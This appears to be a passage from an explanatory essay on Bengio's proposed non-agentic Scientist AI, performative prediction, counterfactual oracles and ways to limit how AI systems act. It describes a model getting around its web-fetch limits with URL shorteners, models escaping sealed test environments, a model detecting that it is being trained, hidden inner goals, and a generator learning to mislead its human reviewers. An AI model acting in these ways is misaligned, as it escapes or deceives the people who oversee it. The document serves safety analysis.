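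The developers also can't choose between versions by their accuracy after release. Suppose two versions fit the archive equally well, and one predicts that a ward will have few infections. In response, the staff stop testing for infections and so record hardly any. If the developers kept that version because its forecast came true, they would be selecting for influence over the staff. In the talk, Bengio also ruled out training on errors that the system expects to make. A system trained to reduce those errors could do so by getting engineers to give it more computing power.

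The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. A user can ask how many people would be injured if the company sold the compound, and training scores the answer by how close it is to the posterior given the existing data. If the company later sells the compound and records the injuries, those records can go into the dataset for a later training run, but they don't affect the version that made the forecast.

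The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and swaps only futures that the prior treats as equally probable. Write *T*(*Q* → *Q*′) for the probability that a training step turns predictor *Q* into predictor *Q*′, and σ*Q* for predictor *Q* with the futures relabelled. Training is consequence-invariant when

$$T(Q \to Q') \;=\; T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') \quad \text{for every such } \sigma$$

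Training would go the same way if someone swapped two equally probable futures. A process that rewarded the Predictor for bringing about one of them would fail this test, because swapping them would change the reward.

The paper illustrates what this symmetry would mean for a finished predictor with a number that rises or falls by one at each step and that a published forecast can nudge either way. To drive the number toward 5, a predictor would have to favour a rise both at 3 and at −3. But if up and down are mirror images, a symmetric predictor that favours a rise at 3 must favour a fall at −3, so it can't keep steering toward 5. It could still steer toward 0, because that rule is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

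Bengio and colleagues say that testing a system's answers would not easily reveal whether its training met the requirement of consequence-invariance. They also haven't yet worked out exactly how this formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. A company could break that rule without changing any code, for instance by keeping whichever version of the system sold best.

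### The research cycle

Scientist AI is meant to help with experiments as well as read about them. In the cycle Bengio and colleagues propose, the system weighs the theories that fit the current data, and a separate generator suggests experiments that would help tell those theories apart. People run or simulate the experiments, and the results go into the next dataset.

The generator is a network that samples experiments, picking those with a higher expected information gain more often. Calculating that gain exactly would take too long, because there are too many combinations of theories and results. The researchers would therefore train another network to estimate it from simulated examples. Each example takes three steps:

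1. The generator proposes an experiment, such as testing the compound on liver cells.
2. The system samples a theory according to its current weight, such as "the compound is toxic".
3. The system samples a result that the theory makes likely, such as "the cells die".

The program then compares the probability of that result under the sampled theory with its average probability over all theories. Suppose "toxic" and "harmless" are equally likely, and the cells die with probability 0.9 if the compound is toxic and 0.1 if it is harmless. The average probability of death is 0.5. If the program samples "toxic" and the cells die, the example scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If they survive, it scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits. Over many examples, the average score approaches 0.53 bits, the expected information gain of the test.

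During training, the generator's score comes from simulated results, so changing anything in the outside world would not raise it. Because information gain does not account for harm, the plan includes a guardrail to screen the generator's suggestions, and the people who run the experiments would be able to refuse them.

The cycle has to wait for each experiment to finish, but not for a full retraining after every result. Once a result has been relabelled, a user can include it in the question, and the Predictor can use it immediately.

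### The safety bound

The Predictor would match the posterior if it were trained with unlimited computing power. Real training stops before that point, and the errors in a nearly correct network might happen to hide a particular harm. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a network.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set amount, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with a system that never answers. If *A*<sub>safe</sub> were 0.69, a safe predictor could at most double the odds of *H*. They use the posterior to estimate how likely *H* is, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

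The theorem sorts predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. It then says that at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \;\leq\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among the randomly initialised networks from which training starts. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band.

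The following numbers are invented to show how the bound works. Suppose there are three bands, and training multiplies the dangerous fraction in each by at most 1,000.

| Loss | Dangerous fraction before training | Highest possible fraction after training | Share of training runs that end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Medium | 5 in a billion | 5 in a million | 9% |
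| Low | 2 in a billion | 2 in a million | 90% |

Here *R*<sub>shell</sub> is 5 in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is 1,000, so the bound is 5 in a million. Weighting each band by its share of the runs gives a lower total of about 2.3 in a million, since most runs end in a band with a smaller dangerous fraction. But if training could multiply the dangerous fraction by 100 million, the bound would be 50%. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would exceed 100% and be uninformative.

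The proof is short because the theorem assumes that *C*<sub>bad</sub> exists, which leaves only the bands to add up. The theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small.

The proposal's argument for a small *R*<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, for the chatbot to gradually harm them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors and the errors were independent, the fraction that made them all would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

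The authors offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are usually related, because the network applies what it learns from one case to similar ones. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If the errors always occurred together, the dangerous fraction would be 1%. The true fraction could lie anywhere between these two figures, and the paper doesn't estimate it for any real system.

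### What the bound assumes

The inequality itself needs little more than a finite *C*<sub>bad</sub>. To conclude that a real system is safe, developers would need to establish several further things:

- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data in order to steer the Predictor.
- Training contains no signal based on the consequences of deployment.
- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss.
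- Training doesn't happen to favour them for some other reason.
- Even a perfect posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use.

The last condition can fail even if every answer passes the check. Suppose each of ten answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.4, just under a threshold of 0.5. If the effects add up, the total increase is 4, which raises a 1% chance of harm to about 36%. The scaffold would therefore need to limit total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

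The paper's argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, misuse by people, attacks that use specially written questions, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. It doesn't show that agents developers build on top of the Predictor are safe. People also have to choose *H*, and the theorem provides no way to check whether they have overlooked a harm.

### Could such a system compete?

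Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it works. Using a search engine or running code already seems to involve planning. If a system without agency can't do these things well, other systems will replace it.

They reply that a system can act without its Predictor being an agent. People can carry out the actions, or developers can write scaffold code to do so, which others can read and audit. The scaffold may search databases or run simulations to improve the answer to the current question, and the Predictor receives the results only as further information. If developers train a component to choose these searches, they should reward it for making the Predictor more accurate and never for its effects on the world.

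This is a good answer to the claim that a non-agentic predictor can't benefit from experiments. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that someone has to intervene, but the Predictor doesn't have to be the one. This doesn't settle whether the arrangement can compete. The authors say that designing a Scientist AI with full agentic abilities is beyond the paper's scope, and that their argument would no longer apply if the Predictor were trained on feedback from its own actions. Developers would therefore give up the training method that has made current agents more reliable at long tasks.

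The 2025 plan suggests that Scientist AI may have an advantage of its own because it could need less real data. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo got most of its practice from games that it generated from the rules. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues hope to learn a compact set of scientific theories from real data, then use it to generate unlimited examples for training the network that answers questions. Programmers already knew the rules of Go, however, and the plan acknowledges that this approach has worked less well where a system must learn the rules itself. It also acknowledges that researchers have tested the proposed methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

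The 2026 paper argues that a good Predictor would keep the abilities of a language model trained on the same data. Relabelling adds information without removing any, so next-word predictions should still be recoverable. The paper doesn't test this.

Even if Scientist AI were used only as a guardrail, it would still have to compete with agents in capability. The 2025 plan says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since a more capable agent might find a harmful action that the guardrail misjudges. If agents improve faster than non-agentic predictors, the guardrail could fall behind when people need it most.

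### When a prediction is also a move

Another objection is that a system is not passive just because its output is called a prediction. A classifier could take a chess position and give each legal move a probability of being the best. A program that always played the most probable move could beat a grandmaster. Bengio and colleagues class a chess AI as goal-directed and a log-likelihood classifier as not goal-directed, but this system seems to be both.

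Suppose developers train one network by reinforcement learning to win at chess, and train a second only to predict the first one's moves. If the second learns to do this perfectly, the two give the same output in every position. Anyone who used those outputs as moves would get the same play from either network, even though only the first was trained to win.

The design partly addresses this. Its rules apply to training, so a network that learned by winning games doesn't qualify as a Predictor, whatever people call its outputs. The second network could qualify if its data were recorded as "this player made this move". When asked how likely White is to win after a certain move, an accurate Predictor has no incentive to skew its answer in White's favour, and it can give Black equally good estimates. A chess agent whose goal was for White to win might give Black bad advice.

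This answer ensures that the Predictor is honest, but someone who wants to win can still do so by following its honest advice. The danger then depends on who asks the questions and what the scaffold does with the answers. If the scaffold repeatedly carries out the Predictor's best suggestion, it turns the Predictor into an agent.

### Goals inside the network

A network could also develop a goal that its training never rewarded. To predict well, it might learn an internal process that searches for plans, and that process might come to influence its answers. Researchers call such a process an inner optimiser.

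In the 2025 talk, Bengio argued that this is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a game of Go, perhaps one move in 100 is good enough to beat a reasonable opponent. A random player would need to make about 100 such moves in a row, and the probability of that is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Predictors that skilfully pursue a harmful goal should likewise make up a tiny share of all possible predictors.

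The rarity of harmful goals among random networks is only weak evidence that training won't produce them, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training is a way of finding rare networks. The argument therefore depends mainly on training giving no signal toward harmful goals. Such a signal can be indirect. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment in pursuit of a goal by imitating recordings of an expert, although it was never rewarded for reaching the goal. A large archive of human behaviour contains many examples of people deceiving others to get what they want.

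This is why the relabelling matters so much to the design. It should let the Predictor learn that certain people deceive others, as a fact about those people, without learning to deceive. Bengio and colleagues also require that the Predictor keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-term plan harder to carry out. They argue that if an inner optimiser did arise, it would have to show up in the explanations or make many coordinated errors on questions about harm, and that the safety bound covers such errors.

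They concede that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in words, so the explanations can't reveal everything. Bengio aims for a weaker guarantee, that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system when it was highly confident, though it might answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out. For uncertain events such as future injuries, people could ask whether the probability lies within a certain range, which has a definite answer. That would be enough for a guardrail that blocks any action the system can't confidently rate as low-risk. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, as data and computing power grow, and an inner optimiser would matter most in a network that had not yet reached that limit.

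### The evidence so far

Nobody has yet shown a full-scale Scientist AI that works. The one experimental study on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by switching off some signals or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing at the time. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and after seeing some examples they could learn to identify the kind of disturbance.

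Developers sometimes switch off signals in this way during training, which is called dropout. The study therefore raises the possibility that a model could detect that it is being trained, whatever data it receives. This is useful evidence about a risk, since a model with hidden goals could behave well only during training. The study doesn't test whether relabelled data or consequence-invariant training would prevent such goals.

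LawZero now has more resources to build a real system. In July 2026 it received donated computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale, according to LawZero (2026). The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the governments of Canada and Germany had provided 300 million Canadian dollars by September. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

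Some of the most useful tests don't need a full-scale system. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an ordinary language model on relabelled data to see whether it becomes more accurate and safer. Researchers could also ask the same question as a fact and as a claim, or in several languages, to check whether the hidden statements keep their meaning.

The safety bound is harder to test. Researchers could refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small by finding many dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss, but a search that found none would not prove the claim, since it might have missed them. Sampling random networks would not help much, because almost none would predict well enough to fall in the low-loss bands where a useful system would be.

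## Whether a predictor stays passive when its predictions change the world

Even a predictor without goals changes events when people act on its predictions. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Traffic forecasts are performative because drivers change their routes in response, and share price forecasts are performative because people trade on them.

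### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. In a simplified version, customers stay fairly calm if the AI announces a risk below 50%, and a run then happens with probability 0.1. If it announces a higher risk, they worry, and a run happens with probability 0.9. Announcements of 10% and 90% would therefore both be accurate, and the state of the bank doesn't determine which one the AI should give.

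A common measure of accuracy is the squared error (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the announced probability and *y* is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability after the announcement is *p*, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term measures how far the announcement is from the truth. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is largest when *p* is 0.5. A weather forecaster can't change *p*, so the only way to reduce the error is to bring *q* closer to *p*. The newspaper's AI can change both terms. In the example, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for either accurate answer, so both score the same.

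Now suppose the bank is weaker, and a run has a probability of 0.3 even when customers are calm. The accurate announcements are 30%, with an average error of 0.21, and 90%, with an average error of 0.09. Announcing the panic now scores better, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than a possible one. A forecaster that maximised this score would triple the chance of a run by making an accurate forecast.

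A false forecast can also score better than an accurate one. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, the probability of an event is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The only accurate forecast is 75%, which has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the true probability to only about 77%, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183.

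Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting has cases like this. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, they design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They also prove that no score can do this for three or more outcomes. When several forecasts would be accurate, the yes-or-no scores favour either the highest or the lowest.

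### When retraining rewards influence

Most predictors don't calculate how announcing a forecast will affect their score. Their developers fit a model to past records, release it, collect new records and fit it again. Each time, they treat the records as fixed and look for the forecast that matches them.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank run, the risk changes smoothly with the announced prediction, and predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. If the first model predicts 50%, the true risk is just under 48%. The next model predicts that figure, which lowers the risk again, and later predictions fall toward 10%. If the first model predicts 70%, the risk is about 72%, and later predictions rise toward 90%. The result depends only on the first prediction, and nothing in the process rewards a model for causing a panic.

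*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining still settles on the model with the largest error, once the effects of the predictions are included. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can have the largest error in its class even when it passes strict tests of calibration, which check its probabilities against actual frequencies.

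Retraining starts to reward influence when someone selects models by how well their forecasts turned out. Suppose a newspaper chain runs a separate model in each of ten towns, all with weak banks like the one above. Models that announce 30% have an average error of 0.21, and models that announce 90% have an average error of 0.09. If the chain keeps copying its most accurate models to the other towns, wanting only accuracy, it will probably end up with ten models that announce 90% and far more bank runs, without any model planning it.

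*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this effect with population-based training, a method that trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But whenever it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step. Guessing above 0.5 therefore made the present error larger and the next one smaller. Learners trained in the ordinary way kept guessing close to zero, but learners in large populations with selection often guessed above 0.5.

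In another test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its reward at the next step by a full point. The researchers had set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should have defected. It nearly always did with ordinary training, but selection often produced learners that cooperated.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice from experience, failed in three of five runs without any selection. The learners in those runs cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that tends to repeat its last choice mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are high, so cooperation looks better than defection.

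Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles readers will click. Showing an article at the top of the page increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked it came back less often. Selection made the predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change more and faster, and changed who used the site more quickly. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak systems could miss the problem.

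To remedy this, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner made the future easier to predict, another got the benefit. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not on the news site. The networks were tiny, and the researchers had built each environment to reward influence. The experiments show that selection can bring out this behaviour even when the score stays the same, but they don't show how often it happens in large systems.

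### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

One remedy is to score a system only on answers that can't affect anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, and at random, a device hides the system's answer before anyone sees it, and an automatic program scores that answer once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system scores zero whatever happens. The system therefore does best by giving the true probability for a world in which nobody reads its answer.

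The drawback is that a forecast made for a world where nobody reads it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast *q*, a company earned a fixed amount *v*. If investors read it, the company earned 0.7*v* + 0.6*q*. For a company with *v* = 6, the correct unread forecast is 6, but if investors read that forecast, the company earns 7.8. A forecast that accounted for its effect on investors would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. With training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

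For warnings, it may be right to ask what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A regulator who learns that a bank will probably fail if nobody reads the warning can step in. But a customer deciding whether to withdraw money needs a forecast that accounts for what all the other readers will do.

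The method also has practical drawbacks. If the device erases one answer in 100, the system gets feedback on only one question in 100, and people sometimes have to do without an answer they need. A program must be able to check the outcome, so the system can learn whether a treatment works only if someone tests it even when the answer is erased. Another problem arises if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first system expects them to read the second one's answer, it is no longer predicting a world free of oracles' influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by placing them only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, but the system's answers then depend on how accurate that world is.

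Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting a system to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. This makes it harder to manipulate people with a long, persuasive message, but even a one-word forecast can start a bank run. They warn that the worst questions for such a system are those where answering can make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. For example, a forecast of many Covid infections may lead the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few may lead it to do nothing, so infections spread. Either forecast would then be wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one probability of many infections with distancing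 and another without it. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. If people also stay at home because they have read the forecast, the forecaster has to make separate predictions for that response too.

Conditional forecasts are still hard to score, because only one of the responses happens. Suppose a weak bank has a 30% risk of a run if the government guarantees its deposits and a 95% risk if it doesn't. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the government gives the guarantee, and the average squared error is 0.21. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk is 99% even with a guarantee, the government may withhold it. The forecaster is then scored only on the honest figure of 95%, with an average error of less than 0.05, and the false figure is never tested.

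Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary accuracy scores can't, in general, remove a forecaster's reason to lie when its predictions affect what happens. One of their two solutions is to tie the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the person making the decision. This removes the reason to lie, but it gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which Bengio wants to avoid.

The other option is to score only the inaccuracy, (*q* − *p*)², and not the unpredictability. This requires several similar cases, because *p* can't be determined from a single run. With two comparable banks, the product (*q* − *y*₁)(*q* − *y*₂) averages out to (*q* − *p*)² if the two outcomes are independent, but they often won't be, because panics spread from one bank to another.

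### Treating the announcement as an intervention

Publishing a forecast is an action, so a predictor can treat it like giving a patient a drug. Bengio and colleagues would train Scientist AI to answer questions such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper announces 30%?" The scaffold then looks for an announcement *q* that remains accurate after its own release:

$$q = Q\big(\text{run} \mid do(\text{announce } q)\big)$$

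The predictor finds two consistent announcements for the weak bank, 30% and 90%. It chooses between them using an explicit rule that people have checked, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. If no announcement is consistent, it can use the one that comes closest.

This is better than leaving the choice to the network, because people can read the rule and change it. But with that rule, the scaffold still chooses outputs for their effect on the world, so it has a small amount of agency even if the network has none.

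The network also has to predict how readers will react, and old forecasts are poor evidence of this. Forecasters mostly announce high risks for weak banks, so the effect of the announcement is hard to separate from the effect of the weakness. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but customers in a real panic may behave differently.

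Requiring training to ignore the consequences of deployment removes the direct reward for influence, but the records used in later training runs will include bank panics that earlier forecasts helped to cause. If the records also include what the newspaper announced, a good predictor can account for the forecasts' effects. Otherwise, it may mistake those effects for facts about the banks.

A company that breaks this rule by keeping whichever version had the best results is in effect doing population-based training slowly and by hand. To avoid this, it would have to compare versions on outcomes that their forecasts couldn't have affected.

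### Is the whole cycle an agent?

Suppose a drug company adopts the research cycle proposed for Scientist AI, with its predictor, generator of experiments, guardrail and human technicians. Together, these parts have knowledge, can act on the world, and choose actions for their expected results, so the whole cycle is an agent even if the predictor isn't. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be agentic.

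This isn't alarming in itself, since any laboratory with a director is an agent in the same sense. Where the goal lies and who can change it matter more for safety. The company's goal is partly in the generator's formula, which favours informative experiments, and partly in the director's questions, the budget, and the guardrail's definition of harm. People can inspect and change all of these much more easily than a goal hidden in a network's parameters.

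The technicians can stop the cycle by refusing to run an experiment. The generator is scored on simulated results, so a refusal doesn't lower its score, and training doesn't reward it for getting around the technicians. Suppose the company later wants to waste less of their time, and trains the generator on records of which proposals they accepted. Training now rewards proposals that win approval, including misleading ones. The generator could become good at getting proposals past the people who are supposed to stop the cycle, even though the predictor hasn't changed.

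Speed matters too. A technician who receives ten proposals a day can think about each one. If a robotic laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a night, reviewing each proposal for ten seconds would take nearly three hours. The technician would probably approve them in batches, and would have little chance of noticing a dangerous experiment despite having the authority to stop it.

The cycle also affects what evidence the predictor gets. If it gives a compound a 95% chance of being toxic, the company will probably drop the compound, and no test will reveal whether the prediction was wrong. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical example in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. Relying on that prediction to treat them less would have put them in danger. The doctors needed to know what would happen under less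 aggressive treatment, which is a question about an intervention.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A programmer can turn even an honest predictor into an agent by building a scaffold around it. The scaffold repeatedly asks the predictor what a highly competent person with some goal would do next, carries out the most probable answer, and includes the result in the next question. The predictor has no stake in the result, but the system as a whole pursues the goal and adapts to setbacks. Suppose the goal is to get a compound approved and a regulator objects. If determined salespeople would usually respond by misleading the regulator, an accurate predictor will give that as the most probable action, and the scaffold will carry it out.

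A different loop takes a list of possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, and carries out the best one. This is the textbook formula for rational choice, with the programmer supplying the goal and the actions. The loop can choose an action that no person would have considered, if the list includes it, so it may be both more capable and harder to predict than the loop that imitates people, which is roughly limited to what capable people would do.

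A guardrail could block harmful steps in either loop, but whoever controls the code can remove it. The developer could keep the predictor on its own computers and screen every question, though that protection would end if someone stole the parameters.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose people ask it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff. For many goals, the best plan would then be to let the tool act as an agent. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might just have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

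A predictor can give people a reason to hand over control even if it has no goals of its own. If a company asks how to find a safe drug within two years, an honest predictor might give a 60% chance of success if people run the laboratory and 85% if the software does. Both figures could be correct. Keeping people in charge would then lower the chance of success by 25 percentage points, and the predictor's honesty would not make the company's choice any easier.

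In the discussion below the post, one reader objects that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not turn itself into an agent, because the agent would not stop. Another replies that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. The objection holds better for tools that don't search for plans. A predictor that only estimates how likely people's plans are to succeed can't add one of its own, though people may write a plan that makes it an agent.

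One commenter asks how to stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The drug company might let its software order cells, then schedule the robots, then approve routine tests, without deciding to build an agent.

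## Designs that allow some action, and what restricting action costs

To avoid drifting into building an agent, a company can decide in advance how much its software may act. It might leave the experiments to people, confine the system to a computer, or limit it to a list of approved actions. It might also teach the system about only one subject, or have it pursue only short-term results. Each design limits how much the system can learn, and developers often combine them.

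### People run the experiments

If the system suggests experiments and people carry them out, it can learn about anything that people are able and willing to test. In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse worked this way with Robin, a group of language-model agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested drugs, and technicians tested them on retinal cells. Robin then analysed the results and suggested more. The second round led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The result comes from tests on cells, so showing that the drug helps patients would take a trial.

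Anyone in the laboratory can stop such a system by refusing to run the next test. The danger is that people will run a test they should have refused. Gwern warns that a reviewer can miss a subtly dangerous answer, and cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people. Reviewers also check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Scientist AI would also suggest tests for people to run, with a guardrail to screen the suggestions before people see them.

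### Simulations and sealed computers

An AI system on a computer with no outside connection can run any code without asking permission. It can learn anything that can be found out by running code, such as which of two programs is faster. Its operators can switch off the machine or restore it to an earlier state.

An AI system that can act only in a simulator can't discover facts that are missing from it, but it may notice that the simulator is wrong. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an experiment in which researchers gave models faulty simulators. Only a couple of the strongest models measured where the simulator was accurate and adjusted their estimates to match. Even these models need something to compare the simulator with, which may not exist for a new compound.

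The other weakness is that the sealed environment may fail to contain the model. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them, before testing begins, to have the model try to break out, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and to confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that face an impossible task often look for a way around it.

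Using several safeguards helps if they fail independently. Suppose a configuration error leaves one test in 1,000 open to the internet, and a monitor misses one escape in 20. In 20,000 tests, about 20 would be open, and if the model tried to get out in all of them, the monitor would miss about one escape. But if the same mistake opened the environment and disabled the monitor, the monitor would add no protection.

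### A fixed list of actions

Developers can also let a system act in the outside world, but only in ways people have listed. This suits laboratories, where robots can perform only a limited set of actions anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had chosen mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. A program checked that the robots could prepare each mixture, and people loaded the machines. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method.

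If people must approve each action, a reviewer can stop the system before it does anything. But reviewers usually judge actions one at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from combining them. Ordering a chemical and heating a flask may each be harmless, but together they could produce a toxin. A list of 20 actions allows 3.2 million different sequences of five.

A listed action may also allow more than intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude got around the limits on its tool for fetching web pages by using services that shorten web addresses, while still making every request through the permitted tool.

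The mentor-consulting agents discussed earlier are a variant in which the agent decides when to ask. This saves the reviewer's time, but it depends on the agent to judge when it needs help.

### Narrow knowledge

Like a chess program, a laboratory controller can work with little information from outside its task. The software in many self-driving laboratories is a statistical optimiser that uses only the settings and results of earlier experiments. Those data were enough to produce the large gains in the benchmarks that Adesiji and colleagues collected.

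Such a system can't plan to mislead its operators, because it has no information about them, and they can switch it off. It can still cause an accident because it lacks information about a danger. If its data contain only temperatures and yields, it may keep raising the temperature until a flask bursts.

A narrow optimiser is also limited in what it can discover. It can find the best dose of the compound it is given, but it can't read a paper and suggest a different compound. A developer who wants that ability will probably start from a language model, which already contains a good deal of knowledge about people and computers.

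### Short horizons

Suppose an agent halves the weight it gives a reward for each day it has to wait. A reward 30 days away then counts for about a billionth as much as one today. The agent has almost no reason to gather resources for next month, or to prevent people from switching it off then. For the same reason, it won't start a 30-day study of liver damage unless people reward it for each day's work.

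Developers can achieve something similar by ending every task after an hour and erasing the agent's memory, which gives people a natural point to stop it. But an agent can do damage within an hour. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. An agent can also leave notes in a file for the next task, which effectively lengthens its horizon. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting the best learners can again favor behavior that improves later results, even when each learner's score covers only the present.

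The designs allow the six ways of learning to different extents:

| | People run the experiments | Sealed computer | Approved list | Narrow knowledge | Short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Yes | Yes | Yes | One subject | Yes |
| Choosing among existing data | From a stored library | From a stored library | If listed | One subject | Yes |
| Asking people | Only the staff | No | If listed | No | For quick answers |
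| Experiments in code or simulation | People start them | Freely | If listed | One subject | Short ones |
| Acting in the outside world | People do it | No | With approval | With fixed equipment | For quick results |
| Changing its own training | People retrain it | Possible unless people forbid it | If listed | Only its model of the subject | Little reason to |
| What can go wrong | People run a harmful test | The seal leaks | Safe steps add up to a harmful plan | It causes accidents out of ignorance | It does harm quickly |
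| Who can stop it | Anyone who refuses to run a test | Whoever controls the machine | The reviewer, before each action | Its operators | Its operators, between tasks |

### What approval costs

Requiring approval slows a system down, and how much it does so depends on how long everything else takes. If an experiment takes time *T* and the wait for approval takes *W*, removing the approval makes the cycle faster by a factor of

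$$\frac{T + W}{T} = 1 + \frac{W}{T}$$

Suppose a cycle of tests on liver cells takes ten days, including two for approval. Without approval it would take eight days, so the laboratory would work 1.25 times as fast. Now suppose an agent is trying to improve a program, and each experiment takes ten minutes plus the same two days (2,880 minutes) for approval. Removing the approval would cut the cycle from 2,890 minutes to ten, making it 289 times as fast.

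| Work | Time without approval | Wait for approval | Speed-up from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year clinical trial | 730 days | 2 days | 1.003 |
| Tests on liver cells | 8 days | 2 days | 1.25 |
| The same tests with faster robots | 1 day | 2 days | 3 |
| One software experiment | 10 minutes | 2 days | 289 |
| One software experiment, prompt reviewer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 |
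| 1,000 software experiments under one approval | about 7 days | 2 days | 1.3 |

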